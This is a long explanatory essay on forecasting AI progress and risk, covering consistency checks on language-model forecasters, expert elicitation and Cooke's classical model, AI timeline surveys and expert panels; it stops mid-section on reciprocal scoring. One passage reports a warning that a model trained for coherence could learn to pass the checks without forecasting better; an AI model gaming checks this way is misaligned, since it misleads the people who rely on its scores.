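Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to grade AI forecasters on questions that won't resolve for years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they tested whether coherence could stand in for accuracy, starting with questions that had already resolved. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the forecasters' training data ended. A language model then wrote related questions, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. Each forecaster answered every question without seeing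 its other answers.

The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For an event given probability a and its opposite given probability b, the best guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

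With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is 0.010. That is less than the 10 cents in the rain example because the price here moves against the trader, who soon runs out of profitable bets. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

The score penalizes the same gap more heavily when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057. This suits tail risks, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters far more than the difference between 40% and 50%.

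Failures were common. The simplest check compares the forecasts for an event and its opposite, and OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed it on 58% of the forecasting-site pairs. The table gives the correlation between each violation score and the Brier score. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
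| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
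| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

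There were at most fifteen forecasters, so a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. The correlations for the two conditional checks were clearly not chance, and the one for the "and" check probably wasn't. One likely reason is that a forecaster can't pass the conditional checks by answering 50% to everything. Those answers satisfy the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules, but the conditional rule requires one of them to be 50% of 50%, which is 25%.

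Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on MMLU, the set of exam questions from the 2022 tournament, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores on the two sets of forecasting questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly with those scores.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link between coherence and accuracy on a narrower task. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, using 14 overlapping questions for each of 100 cases. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91). Coherence also separated the models much more sharply, since the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216.

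But coherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. One model became significantly less coherent when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When the same model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. A forecaster who can see all the questions together can make the answers consistent without learning anything about the world, and people who publish a full set of AI forecasts can nearly always do this.

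### Making forecasts coherent doesn't make them accurate

Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the ones the imaginary trader would move them to. When they used each question and its opposite, four rounds reduced the model's negation violations from 0.036 to 0.004. But its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and its violations of the conditional rule doubled. Using paraphrases instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. Overall, they saw no reliable gain in accuracy. This is consistent with the rain example, because the improvement guaranteed there applied to the two forecasts together. Paleka and colleagues scored only the forecast for the original question, which can get worse.

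*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, and the smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves the second but makes the first, which was exactly right, too high.

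Yuan and colleagues thought that coherence corrections needed to consider the reasoning behind each number. They collected forecasts and the reasons for them from GPT-5.1, then trained a smaller model to read the reasons for a whole group of related forecasts before revising them. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and coherence violations fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasons, the score improved by only 2.7%, about the same as from moving the numbers to the nearest coherent set. A language model without this training produced perfectly coherent forecasts that were 4% less accurate than the originals. So when an AI forecaster's numbers are inconsistent, it is worth reviewing the arguments for each number before changing any of them.

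### Questions that nobody can score yet

Coherence checks are most attractive for distant events. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the 2028 questions to test a small model they had trained on about 50,000 questions from the news. They had rewarded it for accuracy and calibration, not for coherence. Its average violation score still fell by 15%, although its negation score got 46% worse. Learning to forecast seems to make a model somewhat more coherent, but Paleka and colleagues found little sign that making a model more coherent improves its forecasts.

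Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years away. Its forecasts were three to four times less coherent than on next-day questions, but no less coherent at ten years than at two.

These studies show that researchers can measure the coherence of long-range forecasts, but not that coherence predicts their accuracy, because every correlation above comes from questions that resolved within months. The 2028 questions will be the first proper test. The measure could lose its value before then if models are trained to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising incoherence during training, which might well make a model's forecasts more useful. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

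### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence can help us decide which human forecasters to listen to. Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people extra questions logically related to the ones of interest. They moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set, then gave more weight to people whose answers had moved less. In two studies this improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

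Weighting experts by past performance requires questions with known answers, but checking their coherence requires only their own forecasts. It also helps identify people who say 50% when they mean "no idea". A single 50% could be a real estimate, but someone who gives 50% to each of four outcomes, only one of which can happen, isn't estimating their probabilities.

The 30% is the best case. The incoherent forecasters in studies like these were probably guessing or not paying attention. Specialists who have spent years on AI risk may all give coherent forecasts, and then their weights would be nearly equal.

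### 2047 or 2116?

The best-known incoherent forecast about AI comes from the 2023 survey of researchers that produced the 5% median for extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,714 people when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

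A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The combined forecasts went the other way, as they had in two earlier surveys. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the years in which each forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
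| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each person saw only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If everyone had answered both questions the way the two groups did, many would have contradicted themselves.

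Perhaps respondents were answering different questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse. They would have to think such an event quite likely to explain the 69-year gap. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, although its wording rules that out, and respondents in a hurry could easily have misread it the same way.

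People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. On the tasks question, the first half reached 50% after 17 years and the second half after 34. Both halves saw identical definitions, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. If the format of the answer can double the forecast wait, I expect a good part of the 69 years is incoherence too, though we can't tell how much from the survey.

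Coherence checks also can't show which date to believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The pooled forecast is a fair summary of what people said, but it has the same weakness as changing 40% and 50% to 45%. Events are a better guide. Survey respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and it took three. That error counts against the later date more than any comparison of the two answers could.

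Newer evidence is patchy. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a newer expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Under its definition, AI must excel at 90% of the useful tasks in mainly non-physical jobs, and can cost up to five times as much as a person. That is a far easier target than the earlier survey's, which required AI to do every task more cheaply than people, yet the date is three years later. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the panellists are different people and they forecast the date when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. But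 it is a good reason not to read much into a few years' difference between surveys.

### Coherent and wrong: mortgage securities

Before 2008, rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Banks made CDOs by pooling loans or mortgage bonds and selling the income in slices. The safest slice lost money only if a large share of the pool failed. *The Signal and the Noise* (Silver, 2012) reports that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of failing to pay out over five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

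Rating models of this kind simulate many possible futures and count how often each security fails. Their probabilities are automatically coherent because they all come from the same simulated futures. The problem was the models' assumption about how often borrowers would default together. An invented pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, shows how much this assumption matters. The pool's safest slice loses money if more than 15 mortgages default.

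| Assumption | Chance of default for each mortgage | Chance that the safest slice loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowers default independently | 5% | About 1 in 27,000 |
| There is a 10% chance of a housing slump, when each borrower has a 23% chance of default; otherwise it is 3% | 5% | About 1 in 10 |

Both rows would pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks, and they agree about each individual mortgage. Neither row is open to a Dutch book, so only evidence about housing slumps can distinguish them. But much of the data that the agencies relied on came from years when house prices were rising.

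The ratings failure was also narrower than people often remember. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that ordinary AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The ratings failed worst on CDOs built from other mortgage securities, whose risk depended almost entirely on how defaults were linked. A computer model of AI progress passes coherence checks just as automatically, so passing them is no evidence that its assumptions are right.

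### Trusting a theory without data

Some physicists go further and treat a theory's internal success as evidence that it is true. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and is an attempt to unite gravity with the other forces. Nobody has been able to test it directly, because its distinctive effects should appear only at energies far beyond any collider. Many physicists have still trusted it for decades. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that they have respectable reasons.

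One of Dawid's arguments for string theory is that physicists have looked hard for another theory that unites all the forces and haven't found one. Another is that string theory turned out to explain things that nobody built it to explain. His last argument is based on the field's record. The Standard Model of particle physics once had the same two advantages, and experiments later confirmed it, most famously by finding the Higgs boson in 2012, nearly fifty years after physicists predicted it.

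Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, express the first of these reasons in terms of probability. A failed search for rivals is evidence that few exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be true. In an invented example, rivals are equally likely to be few or many, and the theory has a 50% chance of being true if they are few and a 5% chance if they are many. Before any search, the theory's overall chance of being true is therefore 27.5%. If a search would find no rivals 80% of the time when they are few and 40% of the time when they are many, finding none raises that chance to 35%. A failed search does raise the probability if the assumptions hold, but the size of the increase depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

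Critics of this idea include George Ellis and Joe Silk, who argue in *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (2014) that excusing a theory from experimental tests would damage public trust in science. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to gravity, accepts that physicists use arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but denies that the arguments confirm anything. He also points out that many string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a new family of particles, called supersymmetric particles, and it didn't.

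Both sides of the AI debate use versions of the no-alternatives argument. One side says that nobody has found a reliable way to control an AI far more capable than people, and the other says that nobody has described a convincing route to takeover. Each failed search is some evidence, in proportion to how many people searched and how hard they tried. Dawid's appeal to a field's record is much harder to apply to AI. String theorists can point to the success of the Standard Model, whereas the predecessors of people who predict human-level AI from untested arguments include the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which was too optimistic.

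## Expert elicitation: measuring and combining specialists' judgement

The Dartmouth researchers stated their expectations in a funding proposal, and nobody asked them how likely they were to be wrong. Expert elicitation is a structured way to ask specialists what they expect and how uncertain they are. An organiser asks them precise questions, gets a probability or a range for each answer instead of a single best guess, and combines the results. Engineers and earth scientists use it when a decision can't wait for better data.

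### The steps and the biases they address

Protocols differ in detail, but most include these steps:

| Step | What the organisers do | Problem it should reduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing experts | Recruit from each school of thought and record who declines | Hearing mainly from people who share the organisers' views |
| Defining quantities | Ask for something a measurement could settle, with units, a date and conditions | Experts answering different questions |
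| Training | Practise on questions with known answers and show people how often they miss | Overconfidence |
| Eliciting quantiles | Ask for a low and a high value before the middle one | Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number one thinks of |
| Discussion | Collect private answers, then let people compare reasons and revise | Overlooked evidence, and deference to the most senior person in the room |
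| Combination | Apply a rule chosen in advance | Organisers favouring the answers they like |

A quantile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose a glaciologist's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for sea-level rise are 10, 30 and 90 centimetres. The glaciologist then sees a 90% chance that the rise will be between 10 and 90 centimetres, and an even chance that it will exceed 30. People who start from a best guess usually make the range around it too narrow. An interviewer can counter this by asking the expert to imagine that the true figure is 120 centimetres and explain how that happened. If the expert can easily explain it, the range was too narrow.

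Protocols differ mainly in the last two steps. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts argue until they agree on what an impartial observer should believe after hearing them all. The discussion brings out evidence that only one of them knew, but it can also lead the whole group into the same mistake. In other protocols, organisers keep the experts' answers separate and combine them arithmetically.

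In a 2014 article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades running elicitations, described how they go wrong. Morgan insists that experts state probabilities as numbers, because they may use the same word for very different probabilities. Members of a scientific advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave minimum probabilities for the word "likely" that differed by a factor of 10,000.

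One abuse of elicitation is to use it as a cheap substitute for research. Morgan thinks it should come after the best available research, and only if a decision can't wait for more. Another abuse is to ask people about things nobody can predict, since a careful interview will still produce a number. Morgan also warns against combining the judgements of experts who hold different theories. In a study of sulphur pollution, the estimated number of deaths depended mostly on which health expert the analysts believed, so an average would have hidden the most important finding.

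All three warnings apply to AI takeover. People disagree about whether anyone has predictive knowledge of it. The experts who put the risk near zero also often have a different picture of AI from those who put it at 20%, so an average of 10% might describe nobody's view.

### Cooke's classical model

If organisers do combine the answers, they can weight all experts equally or give more weight to those with better judgement. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for deciding who gets more, now called the classical model. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The experts' weights depend entirely on how well they answer the seed questions.

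Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question. These divide the possible values into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the actual shares sᵢ. With N seed questions, the calibration score is

C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

The sum is zero when the actual shares match the expected ones and grows as the two diverge. χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large 2N times the sum gets by luck alone. C is therefore the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would score this badly or worse. A score near 1 is good, and a score of 0.001 means that luck is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

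An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the model also measures how much each range narrows things down. The organisers set a background range for each question, a little wider than all the experts' answers and the true value together. If rᵢ is the share of that background range that bin i takes up, the information score is the average over all questions of

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

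An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if C reaches a cut-off α, and zero otherwise. Organisers can fix α in advance or choose the value that makes the combined forecast do best on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts have each answered ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic short, every question has a background range of 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three quantiles every time.

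| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 15, 40, 70 | 25, 40, 55 |
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Share of the weight | 76% | 24% |

A's sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and a calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83% of the time. B's sum is 0.311, which gives 6.2 and a chance of only 10%. B's narrower ranges give a much higher information score, but not enough to offset the poorer calibration.

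Suppose A and B each give the same quantiles as before for the question that matters, and a disaster follows if the true value is above 55. A then puts the chance of disaster at about 27.5% and B at 5%. Combining these with equal weights gives 16%, and with Cooke's weights 22%.

The calibration score, C, falls quickly as misses increase. If six of the ten true values had landed outside B's 90% ranges (three on each side) instead of four, C would have been about 0.002. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would then have received no weight, and the combined answer would have been A's 27.5%.

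### Whether performance weights help

Weights chosen to suit a set of seed questions will score well on those same questions. For a fairer test, Abigail Colson and Cooke in 2017 used 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all the ways of splitting the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about once in a thousand tries.

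The score, however, was the product of calibration and information. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. The weights are probably the better choice for someone who wants a narrower range, but there is less reason to use them when the main concern is a surprise outside the range, as it usually is for people worried about catastrophes. In an earlier test on fewer studies, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no reliable advantage for the weights.

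Even the larger test only used performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. The questions that matter are usually further in the future or about conditions nobody has seen, and skill may not carry over to them. Organisers try to reduce this problem by choosing seed questions from the same field. Such questions are fairly easy to find for a volcano with a long record of eruptions. For AI takeover, the obvious seed questions are about benchmark scores and company revenues, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

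Seed questions also provide very little evidence about the ends of an expert's range. With ten questions, a calibrated expert should expect an average of only 0.5 true values above their 95% quantiles, which is too few to check whether those upper limits are right. AI systems could answer enough seed questions to make this check possible. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions.

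### Energy costs and ice sheets

Jing Meng and colleagues published one of the few checks on elicited forecasts in a field with slow feedback, in a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took experts' earlier forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. They also tested simple formulas, using only data that would have been available when each forecast began. One formula was Wright's law:

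cost = a × (total production so far)^(−b)

Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. If b is 0.32, each doubling makes the technology about 20% cheaper. Under another formula, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer to it. Almost every forecast, whether from experts or formulas, underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the formulas'.

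The experts were overconfident and missed in the same direction, two errors that training is supposed to prevent. No weighting scheme can fix the second error, because if every expert's median is too high, every weighted average of those medians is too high as well. The result is a good reason to compare any set of elicited forecasts with a trend line, where one exists.

A trend line is much less useful for ice sheets. The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could lose ice faster through processes that have hardly begun, and computer models of them are still poor. In a study published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 and weighted their answers with the classical model. The table gives the combined estimates.

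| Warming | Median | 95% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the 95% quantile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise is about three and a half times the median. A sea wall built for the median would have an even chance of being too low. Bamber and colleagues then added the expansion of warmer water and the melting of mountain glaciers, which put the 95% quantile for total sea-level rise above two metres. They recommended that planners take such a rise seriously.

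Nobody can score these figures until 2100. But the experts' uncertainty had grown since the United Nations climate panel's 2013 report, mainly because more research had made them less sure how fast the ice would flow into the sea. This suggests that a few more years of study may not narrow the estimates of AI risk.

### Comparing AI experts with everyone else

Before weighting AI experts' forecasts, one might ask whether they differ from other people's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's apparent finding in 2012 that they don't was the result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

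The study's public data had no column for who was an expert, only one for how each person had arrived at a prediction, with options such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was on 62 of the 95 predictions, exactly the number of expert predictions in the study, so someone had apparently read it as "this person is an expert". That reading would put an expert who gave a detailed argument among the non-experts, and it could count a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

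The 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague used the same 95 predictions, so its nearly identical spreads for experts (26 years) and non-experts (27 years) are not evidence that expertise makes no difference.

Armstrong later sorted the predictions by what people actually did. The figures are shares of each group's predictions:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
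| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't make any group more accurate. Researchers working on general AI may know more about it, or people who already expected it soon may have chosen to work on it. Either way, an organiser who recruits only these researchers will get early dates.

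No one published the correction for four years, and Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had released their data. Outsiders can't find such errors when an elicitation publishes only a median.

### Who answers the AI panel's questions

The most thorough elicitation on AI so far is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Earlier surveys, including the one of AI researchers that produced the dates 2047 and 2116, mostly invited people who had published at machine-learning conferences. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the panel's roughly monthly surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

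Murphy and colleagues built several of the usual safeguards into the design. Each question comes with background data and rules for deciding the outcome. For many quantities, panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and explain their reasons in writing. Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part, and prizes for accuracy are based on proper scoring rules. The organisers can also repeat a question to the same people later to see who has changed their mind.

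The panel still involves much less work than a full elicitation. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, about half as long as the median superforecaster. Nobody interviews the panellists or asks them to explain how their ranges might be wrong. The widest range they give is meant to contain the true value only half the time, so even perfect results wouldn't show how well they judge extremes.

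Background data can also mislead. When the panel forecast what share of working hours AI would assist by 2030, the organisers told them that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the same research put it at around 4%. The median forecast was 18%, and nobody knows what it would have been if the panel had been given the 4% figure.

Getting busy people to answer at all is harder. The organisers' lists for the four groups included about 4,000 people, 280 of whom completed a survey.

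| Group | On the lists | Took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

The other 59 experts came from recommendations and other lists. People in the AI industry, who are most likely to have seen unreleased systems, were the least likely to take part. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents.

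Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a polling method. They gave some respondents more weight and others less until the totals for age, education, laboratory employment and so on roughly matched those of the people they set out to survey. This made no real difference to the main results, so the surplus of effective altruists probably isn't distorting them. But raking works only if the laboratory employees who answered think like the ones who didn't. If the people closest to the newest systems were too busy or too bound by secrecy to reply, giving their colleagues more weight won't recover what those people know.

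The organisers combine answers mainly by taking the median, with no weights for past performance. They also publish pooled distributions, which mix every expert's range into one. About half of the variation in these comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A pooled distribution shows both, but Murphy and colleagues point out that mixing well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a badly calibrated one. The pooled distribution may therefore not be the most accurate forecast.

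### How quickly events overtook the panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel gave its longest-range forecasts yet. The median expert's date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence comes from this survey, and it depends on a condition that is easy to miss. Experts first gave the chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI exists, and the median was 80%. Only then did they say when, supposing that it happened. The median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is closer to 2057. (This is rough, because the medians may come from different people.)

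Respondents to the same survey forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, experts' answers had risen by only 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and superforecasters' by 0.4.

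One of the survey's short-term forecasts began to look too low before the survey had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The highest estimate was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected over eight months had therefore occurred in the first 18 days.

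The experts' figure implies that the record would double about every seven months. That was close to the long-run trend METR had published in 2025. But METR had also noted faster growth in the most recent models, so extending the trend would work only if the forecaster chose the right period to extend.

The panel had underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But a reader's comment under the post points out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier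 models had already solved three between them. The panel's forecast was clearly too low, but by less than five years of progress.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's benchmark scores, so these misses fit a pattern, though not a universal one. The benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close, although the one large miss was also too low. The panel's misses are a reason to raise its other benchmark forecasts, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date, because someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect slow progress on replacing workers.

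### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers for all three deadlines. The last column shows Dan Mayland's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland is a superforecaster who also works on the panel.

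| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed it. The median expert had given a 10% chance to an outcome that occurred about a year after the forecast.

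But the forecast could still earn an excellent score. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution, and five specialists then judge whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without the AI. The institute's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. Mayland noticed this and cut the 2027 forecast almost to zero, since any solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. If the organisers follow the prize rules, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the experts' 10% will get a Brier penalty of 0.01. If they accept an earlier statement from the institute, the question could resolve as "yes", and the penalty would be 0.81.

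The 10% therefore mixes two different beliefs. Some experts gave low numbers because of the two-year rule. Others doubted that AI could do the work at all, and wrote that it lacked the creativity or would need an entirely new design. The first group understood the question well and the second was wrong about AI, but the median doesn't separate them. The organisers had defined the outcome carefully, as a good protocol requires, and in doing so had asked about something slightly different from what most readers wanted to know. (They have had wording trouble elsewhere too, and revised their report of another question after a reader found an error in how they had described it.)

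The two-year rule is a much weaker excuse for the 2030 forecast, because a solution published as late as 2028 could still count. If that question resolves as "yes", the median expert's 20% will get a penalty of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% a penalty of 0.36. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, for a penalty of at least 0.81, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

Much of that disagreement arose because the experts believed different people. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. Experts with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore it or dismiss it as company talk. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of the problems. Hassabis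 had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic and the president had none, but Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, although a rival company got there first.

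## Scoring forecasters against one another

The panel can pay accuracy prizes on the Millennium Prize question because someone will eventually settle it. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize paid in 2100 gives people little reason to work hard now. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests instead paying forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say.

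### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other, and gives both teams the same question. Each person's prize then depends on the other team's median, for example:

prize = $100 − $4 × (f − m)²

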